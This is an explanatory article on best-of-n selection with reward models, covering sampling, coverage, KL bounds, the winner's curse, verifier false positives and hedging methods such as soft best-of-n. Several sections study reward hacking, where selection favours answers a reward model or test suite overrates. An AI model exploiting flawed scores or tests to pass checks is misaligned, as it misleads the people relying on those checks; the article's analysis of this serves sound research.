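# Best-of-n selection with reward models: how uncertainty can guide it, and how it compares with voting

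## Sampling many answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model, called the base model, answers the same question n times. A second model, called the reward model, scores each complete answer, or candidate, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Best-of-n is a form of test-time scaling, a family of techniques that use extra computation when a model answers questions rather than during training.

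Most experiments on the subject use open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. Researchers can tell immediately whether the selected answer to such a problem is right, but results on school mathematics may not hold for open-ended writing or for much larger models.

### Why repeated samples differ

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and sampling means drawing one answer from it. Two samples may differ at an early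 token, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, that small difference can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer.

Developers usually control this randomness with a number called the temperature, T. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and divides it by T before converting the scores into probabilities. At T = 1, sampling follows the learned distribution unchanged. Lower values favor the most likely tokens more strongly, and higher values make the probabilities more even. If there are only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 the model always takes the top token, so every run gives the same answer and best-of-n has no benefit. But even at T = 1, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes, sampling sometimes picks a very improbable token and the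 text degenerates. Developers often guard against this by restricting each draw to the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p sampling).

The choice of temperature also affects which questions the base model can solve. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested the open model Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem at T = 0.6, the model solved 60.0% of the problems at least once. With 1,024 attempts at each of twelve temperatures up to 1.2, it solved 73.3%. The difference is only four problems, but raising the count to 13,312 at a single temperature solved no new ones, so the larger number of samples does not explain it.

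### What the score stands for

The true reward is the quality a user wants from an answer, such as correctness. The selector has no access to the true reward, so it uses a proxy score, a number from a reward model that developers trained to reflect that quality.

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. It is often trained on human preferences, which are collected by showing people two answers to the same prompt and having them mark the better one. Developers add a small output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then train it to give the preferred answer the higher number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If r_i and r_j are the scores of answers i and j, the probability that a person prefers i is σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen −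 r_rejected) over the collected pairs. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding the same constant to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.2 on its own is little help in judging whether an answer is any good.

For problems with a known solution, developers can use correctness labels instead. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. Its output is an estimated probability that the solution is correct. The labels have a known weakness, since some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still count as correct. (The textbook reserves the name "outcome reward model" for models with this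 kind of training, though usage varies.)

A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution, even if the solution is unfinished. Its training data needs a label for every step. Human annotators can mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. A cheaper method is to have a language model continue from the end of a step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes this method among others. A human label records whether the step is valid, while the count estimates the chance of eventual success from that point, which also depends on the model doing the continuing. To rank finished answers with a PRM, developers have to combine the step scores, for instance by taking the average or minimum.

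A general language model can also act as a judge without special training. The developer writes grading instructions, supplies the question with one or two candidates, and reads off a grade or a preference. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improves such judges with a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluations and separate criteria. Fine scales matter because coarse grades produce ties. In a grade-school mathematics experiment in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), the share of ties for the top score rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two candidates to eight. The same approach extends to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes how a score-based verifier can turn a whole recorded run into one number.

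Some tasks come with an exact checker. Lean's proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and unit tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output. Here the proxy and the true reward nearly match, although tests are less reliable than proof checkers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. "Verifier" is the general word for anything that judges a candidate, whether a trained reward model, a prompted judge or an exact checker.

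### The algorithm and its cost

Best-of-n takes three steps:

1. Sample n candidates from the base model for the same question, each independently of the others.
2. Give each candidate a proxy score with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Best-of-n selection requires n generations and n scoring passes. Generation usually takes most of the compute, because the base model runs once for every token it generates, while an ordinary reward model processes a finished answer in a single pass. The candidates are independent, so a system with enough hardware can generate them in parallel and keep the waiting time well below n times that of one answer.

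Selectors that compare candidates in pairs need more calls, because eight candidates make 28 pairs, but they can still be affordable. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 75.48% with one comparison per pair, at a total cost of $0.97 per task. Three comparisons per pair raised the score to 76.16% and the cost to $1.10.

The last step uses only the order of the scores, so the reward model needs to rank the best candidate first. A model that overrates every candidate by the same amount will still select the same answer. As Park and colleagues point out, this means best-of-n does not require scores that match real probabilities of success.

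The method goes back to work at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries. They used best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, to study what happens when a system optimizes against those reward models. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to mathematics, ranking 100 solutions per problem, and reported that this improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, selected among 4, 16 or 64 answers from a model that could search the web. People preferred the best-of-64 answers of their largest model to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which changes the base model, people preferred its answers to the ordinary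 ones 58% of the time.

### Having a correct answer and picking it

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n are wrong is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Researchers call this second probability pass@n, and they call its average over a set of questions coverage. Theorists also use "coverage" for a ratio of probabilities.

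Suppose a single attempt at a hard question has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct. With n = 64, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. On average, the pool holds about three correct candidates and 61 wrong ones. Picking at random would still give a correct answer only 5% of the time, so a perfect selector would improve accuracy by 91 percentage points.

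A small flaw in the reward model can eliminate most of the benefit of sampling many answers. For example, a reward model might always rank correct answers above ordinary wrong ones, but score one wrong answer in 50 above every correct answer. If about 61 of 64 candidates are wrong, the pool usually includes at least one of these misleading answers, so best-of-64 would return a correct answer only about 28% of the time.

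The formula applies to one question at a time, and plugging in an average p can greatly overstate coverage. If half the questions have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average is again 0.05, but 64 samples cover only about 50% of the questions. As n grows, coverage approaches the share of questions that the base model has any chance of answering correctly. Sunkaraneni and colleagues derive this ceiling formally, and no selector can raise it. In their software-repair experiment, doubling the pool from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

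Selection can fall far short of coverage. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried several selection methods, including a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The researchers also read 105 solutions with correct answers to easier problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. This suggests that correct answers were seldom lucky guesses, and that a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

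More recent results are mixed. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested selection on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, a pool of eight contained a correct patch for 79.0%, and their selector chose a correct patch for 76.4%. The selector therefore gained 9.4 points, or 78% of the 12 points that perfect selection would have gained. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct patch in the pool, so better selection could have solved only the other 11%. On the harder levels of MATH, selection raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, and the pool contained a correct answer for 75.0% of problems.

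These figures conflict less with the 2024 ones than they seem to. A model that already solves two tasks in three will rarely produce only one correct patch in eight attempts. At 10,000 samples, the last gains in coverage come from problems on which correct answers are extremely rare. The selectors also differed. Sunkaraneni and colleagues first rejected weak candidates and then compared the rest in pairs, whereas the earlier reward model scored each candidate separately. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the gap between coverage and selection accuracy still widens with n for a newer method, in which models check their own answers.

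How much a selector recovers also depends on the information it has. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept one pool of software patches fixed, with a coverage of 79.2%, and gave the model comparing the patches access to the code repository. The share of the available gain that it recovered rose from 24% to 40%. Repeating the comparisons can also help if the judge is right more often than not and its errors are independent, but it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

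Learned scores can contain errors of that sort. A reward model is trained on a limited set of answers, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that its scores can change substantially when only the surface wording of an answer changes. It therefore matters whether a particular candidate's score can be trusted, especially since a larger n can make results worse when the reward model is inaccurate (*Best-of-Majority*, 2025). It is also unclear in advance whether a reward model selects better than self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), self-consistency reached 45% on a MATH test where a 1-billion-parameter model's coverage was 88%.

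## Why more samples can make the chosen answer worse

Adding candidates to the pool can only raise the highest proxy score or leave it unchanged, but the true reward of the candidate with that score can also fall. Let V(n) be the average true reward of the candidate selected from a pool of n. On problems with checkable answers, V(n) is the accuracy of best-of-n.

Overoptimization, or reward hacking, means selecting so hard on the proxy score that V(n) levels off or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a stricter definition, limited to cases where a higher proxy score brings a lower true reward. The distinction matters because once V(n) has passed a peak, a smaller n would give better answers for less compute, whereas on a plateau extra samples only waste compute. The selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried on MATH had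 plateaued by 100 samples.

A reward model can be weak without making the chosen answer worse as n grows. If it scored candidates at random, V(n) would equal V(1) for every n, and a model slightly better than chance could raise V(n) slowly without ever causing a decline. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, which rules out a decline. Between these extremes, how V(n) changes with n depends on which candidates the reward model overrates, and by how much.

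### How far selection moves from the base model

Best-of-n makes some answers more likely than they are under the base model and others less likely. Researchers usually measure the size of this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the base model and q(y) its probability after selection, then

KL = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The KL divergence is zero when selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

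For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each candidate's score with its quantile u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower. A random candidate's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n quantiles has density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by that factor. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, so the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) is log n − (n − 1)/n.

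The formula gives a distance of 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.24 nats for n = 512. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples. The factor n·u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before.

The KL formula does not include the reward model, so a model that gave every possible answer an arbitrary fixed score would shift the distribution as far as a perfect one. KL therefore measures how much selection has taken place, and a large value does not by itself show that selection has done harm.

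The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which is less than double its original probability of 1/2, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

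The formula is nearly exact when the pool is unlikely to contain the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a probability above δ. With n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats. Long mathematical solutions will often meet this condition, unlike one-letter answers to multiple-choice questions.

They also prove that, measured by the same score, the winner beats a fresh sample from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16 and 99.8% for n = 512. Most of the improvement in rank therefore comes at small n, while the value of the KL formula keeps growing with n.

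### Why the winner's score is too high

A candidate can have the top score because it is good or because the reward model overrated it. Selection favors both kinds of candidate.

In a simple model, the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average, so the highest-scoring of 16 samples has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.77, or about 2.50. When both means are zero, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected true reward as the score times Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)). Here that fraction is one half, so the chosen sample has an expected true reward of only about 1.25.

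| n | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true reward | Expected true reward with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 512 | 4.30 | 2.15 | 3.04 |

Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and it is a form of regression to the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its expected size as the share of the score's variance that comes from error, multiplied by the winner's expected lead over the average candidate. For n = 16, that is 0.5 × 2.50, or 1.25.

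The proxy score overstates the true reward by more as n grows, but the true reward grows too. Larger errors only slow that growth. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the expected true reward would rise from 0.56 at n = 16 to 0.96 at n = 512. Such a reward model is weak, but it doesn't cause overoptimization in the strict sense. A widening gap between proxy score and true reward is therefore not enough evidence that the chosen answers are getting worse.

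### Errors that reverse the gain

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which kinds of error do cause a decline. They define Q(u) as the average true reward of candidates at score quantile u. The accuracy or quality of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) moves toward u = 1. At n = 64, almost half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as the score rises, V(n) never falls as n grows, so V(n) can fall only if there is a range of high scores in which a higher score means a worse candidate on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has at most one peak.

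Such a defect can be hard to detect at small n. If two reward models differ only in how they rank the top 0.1% of candidates, their accuracies can differ by at most 1.6 percentage points at n = 16, but by up to 40 points at n = 512. A standard test that averages over all scores could easily miss the difference.

Gui and colleagues then assume that the true reward has a maximum and a minimum, and derive how V(n) behaves as n grows without limit.

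| Error in the score | Limit of V(n) | Course of V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | The best possible true reward | Keeps rising |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | Between the average and the best | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | The average of unselected candidates | Falls back after any gain |
| Normal, with a size that depends on quality | The quality level with the largest errors | Can end below random choice |

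How informative a high score is depends on the tails of the error distribution. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a perfect candidate needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a worthless one needs an error of 10. Under a standard normal distribution, the density at 9 is about 13,000 times the density at 10, so the score is strong evidence that the candidate is perfect rather than worthless. Under a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the ratio is 2.7, however high the score. Under Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it is 1.5 for a score of 10 and only 1.04 for a score of 100. Very high scores under Student's t therefore contain almost no information about quality, and best-of-n approaches a random choice.

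Errors that depend on an answer's quality can do more damage, because the chosen answer may be worse than one picked at random. A reward model might score correct solutions consistently but wrong ones erratically, with a few wrong ones scored far too high. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this case using one normal distribution of scores for correct answers and another for wrong answers. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with n, because the means matter most in a small pool, and then falls toward zero as the spreads come to matter more.

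They estimate that the turn comes near

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With means one point apart and σ_c = 1, the estimate is about 3,000 samples if σ_w = 1.25, but only about 7 if σ_w = 1.5. It is a rough guide: it marks the pool size at which the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score, and it ignores the share of candidates that are correct.

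Yano and colleagues also propose a way to estimate n* without correctness labels. They fit two normal curves to the scores in a pool and assume the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. This assumption fails when the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, and in that case sampling more may make the chosen answer worse from the start.

Direct evidence on the error tails of real reward models is limited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Light tails in the scores suggest light tails in the errors but do not prove them. The paper also notes that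 its favorable results for light tails require errors to be independent of true quality, which seems not to hold in practice.

Their most severe result concerns training with a KL penalty. When errors are heavy-tailed, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at almost no KL distance from the base model, while its true reward stays at the base model's level. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that best-of-n avoids this extreme for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the reward it can reach grows no faster than a power of log n. Best-of-n can still show the slower return to average quality in the table.

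### Declines in experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements. They needed the true reward of a very large number of answers, and human labels would have cost too much. They therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They could then select answers by proxy score and look up the gold reward of each selected answer.

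The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves for best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold reward over the base model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. If the peak were at n = 16, for example, the whole gain would be gone at about n = 4,200. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions with samples up to n = 60,000.

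Larger proxy models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, for the reason given above. They attributed most of it to out-of-distribution answers, meaning answers unlike the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will then favor answers that are too long.

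The main limitation of the design is that the gold reward comes from another neural network of the same family, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that network's scores and what people want. A year earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had seen a decline with real correctness labels. On GSM8K, their set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

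Later work has found similar patterns elsewhere. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the performance of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows. In a robot-control experiment, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found that selection from larger pools increasingly favored candidates with over-optimistic scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the related formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes training methods that use no separate reward model.

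Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and n went up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply. Their theory also implies that the useful KL distance grows only with log M. A value of n that is safe for a well-trained reward model may therefore be too large for one trained on little data.

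### How common the decline is

Gui and colleagues turned their analysis into a diagnostic, called tail excess, that developers can run before choosing n. It requires a set of problems with many candidates each and a correctness label for every candidate. Tail excess is the average true reward of the highest-scoring candidates minus that of all candidates. A negative value means that the highest-scoring candidates are worse, on average, than a random pick. Rescaling the scores does not change tail excess, because it uses only their order.

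In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the error shapes mostly had the predicted effects. Normal errors that were independent of quality never produced a decline. When normal errors were larger for worse candidates, accuracy declined in four of the simulated cases, and the largest drop ended below random choice. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every level of correlation between score and true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, V(n) was still rising at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually returns to the average. V(n) can therefore still fall in larger pools even if it rises up to the largest pool tested.

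In the next test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and four reward models scored them. With both the question and the answer as input, none of the reward models produced a statistically supported decline in accuracy as n grew. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, received only the answers, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. With the normal input format but the question masked, the decline was only 0.8 points and could have been chance. The missing question therefore doesn't fully explain the larger decline, and the change in input format may have caused much of it.

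The broadest test used public data with 32 answers per prompt. It ran 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code, for 65 combinations. Tail excess was negative in six of them, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Only one combination, Eurus-RM-7B on MBPP+, met the study's strict criteria for a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32. Three other models lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these was Nemotron-340B, so even a large reward model can make results worse.

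Gui and colleagues tested whether the diagnostic helps in practice by using half of the data to detect a negative tail excess and choose a limit on n, and the other half to measure the benefit. On the six affected combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32. A form of soft best-of-n, which draws a candidate at random but favors higher scores, produced a gain within 0.1 points of that. Tail excess and ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted very well where a limit would help, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend tail excess as an additional check. Its advantage is that it shows which values of n are at risk.

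These results make overoptimization look less common than the early curves suggest, at least for current reward models on checkable tasks with at most a few hundred candidates. The early experiments used much larger pools, and Gao and colleagues included some very small reward models. The newer results provide little evidence about n = 10,000. Even if the rate across combinations is low, a developer's own combination may still be affected. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion that best-of-n can be optimal by one standard measure if n is well tuned, but remains vulnerable to reward hacking.

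### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some verifiers don't rank candidates. A test suite, for example, accepts or rejects each program, and the system returns one of the accepted programs. Wrong programs that pass the tests therefore limit how accurate the system can be.

Consider a question on which 10% of candidates are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 candidates, it accepts nine of the ten correct ones and nine of the 90 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right only half the time, however many candidates the system draws. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for any n. If a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, the rate is

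(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

With a = 0.09 and s = 0.18, the success rate is 9% for one candidate, 27% for four and 48% for 16, and it never exceeds 50% however many candidates there are. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is correct is 81%.

Accepting wrong candidates does much more harm here than rejecting correct ones, because more sampling can make up for rejected correct answers but cannot remove wrong answers that pass. If the verifier accepted every correct candidate, the ceiling would rise only from 50% to 53%. If it instead accepted 1% of wrong candidates rather than 10%, the ceiling would rise to 91%.

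Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. They used the original tests from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks as the verifier, and much more extensive tests to judge whether programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones.

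Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing programs that were truly correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. These models could not match that accuracy however many samples they drew and checked against the original tests. The finding applies to human-written tests with known gaps, and the researchers left open how tests written by language models would change it.

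The ceiling alone produces a plateau. Net benefit declines with more samples once wrong programs do harm, as a hidden bug in deployed software can. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and calculated the net benefit for different limits on the number of attempts, ignoring the compute used. At this ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At high enough ratios, the best limit was zero.

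This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts. The tasks that remain are harder, so programs that pass on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore rises with the number of attempts, even though each new sample is no worse than the last.

The term "false positive rate" can cause confusion when comparing these results with later ones. Iyengar uses it to mean the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. On HumanEval, this share rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The share of passing programs that are wrong, which sets the ceiling, falls with model strength. Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but their wrong programs are harder for the tests to catch.

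Asking a fallible judge again does not necessarily raise the limit on accuracy. Iyengar studied eight language models as judges of answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted slightly more of both, and final accuracy barely changed, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting over nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points at n = 64.

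Ranking the candidates can avoid this ceiling, but only if the highest scores are reliable. Iyengar also selected the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500 this gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

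## Selection rules that stay close to the model's usual answers

When best-of-n makes answers worse, it is because the reward model overrates some high-scoring answers. The reward model tends to be more accurate on the answers that the base model gives most often, so one remedy is to limit how far selection can move away from the base model's distribution. The limit applies to the selection probabilities as a whole, so it doesn't require estimating whether a particular candidate's score can be trusted.

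The simplest way to stay close to the model's usual answers is to keep n small, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. But a small pool contains fewer good answers, so researchers have proposed rules that set the strength of selection separately from the number of samples.

### Soft best-of-n

Let p be the base model's distribution over answers, q the distribution after selection, and s(y) the proxy score of answer y. A common goal is to find the q that maximizes

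(average score under q) − β · KL(q‖p),

where the KL divergence measures the shift away from the base model and β sets its price. The solution is called the tilted distribution. It multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential factor, so that q(y) is proportional to p(y) · e^(s(y)/β). No system can sample from it directly, because finding the constant of proportionality would require a sum over every possible answer.

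*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method that approximates the tilted distribution with a pool of n candidates. Only the last step of best-of-n changes. Instead of returning the top candidate, the system draws one at random, and candidate i has probability

e^(s_i/β) / Σ_j e^(s_j/β).

Suppose four candidates have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, their probabilities are 1.5%, 4.1%, 11.2% and 83.1%. As β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, the four probabilities approach 25% each, which is equivalent to taking a single sample from the base model.

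With β fixed, a larger pool strengthens the selection only up to a limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n with β = 0.2 never makes an answer more than e^5, or about 148, times as likely as before, however large n is. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the method approaches the tilted distribution at a rate of 1/n, with a remaining KL divergence of at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n for scores in this range. With n = 1,000, this bound is 0.04 nats for β = 0.2 but 5.5 nats for β = 0.1, so stronger selection needs many more samples for the same guarantee.

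### Choosing how strongly to select

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the choice of β or n as hedging, because the system uses the proxy score without relying on it completely. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, a second approximation to the tilted distribution. For each question, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates.

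Randomizing the pool size brings the selection close to the tilted distribution. At score quantile u, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaged over the Poisson pool sizes, this factor becomes (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)), which is close to an exponential function of u. When the scores are quantiles, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted distribution at the same average score. Its advantage over soft best-of-n is having one setting instead of two. It does not prevent overoptimization by itself, because the true reward can still fall when μ is too large.

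Khalaf and colleagues therefore added HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best value of n, β or μ. It requires a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward for each. In practice, the true reward could come from a stronger judge or a larger reward model that would be too expensive to run on every question. The developer does this calibration once and needs no access to the base model's probabilities. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles, calculates how the average true reward changes with the setting, and finds the point where the rate of change is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

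∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is again the average true reward at score quantile u. The left side is the derivative of V(n). For soft best-of-n, the condition is that proxy score and true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers. As long as the covariance is positive, stronger selection still raises the true reward.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as the setting changes. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. For example, if Q(u) were u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, V(n) would equal n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 30) + n/(n + 1,000). This rises from 0.47 at n = 1 to 0.70 at n = 5, falls to 0.31 at n = 100, and rises again to 0.91 at n = 10,000. The theorem needs an extra condition, such as the one Gui and colleagues use, that Q rises to a single peak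 and then falls. Without it, HedgeTune could stop at a peak that is not the highest.

The calibration set also has to be large enough to include many high-scoring answers. At large n, the result depends mostly on the top 1% of scores, and a set of 1,000 labeled answers has only ten in that range.

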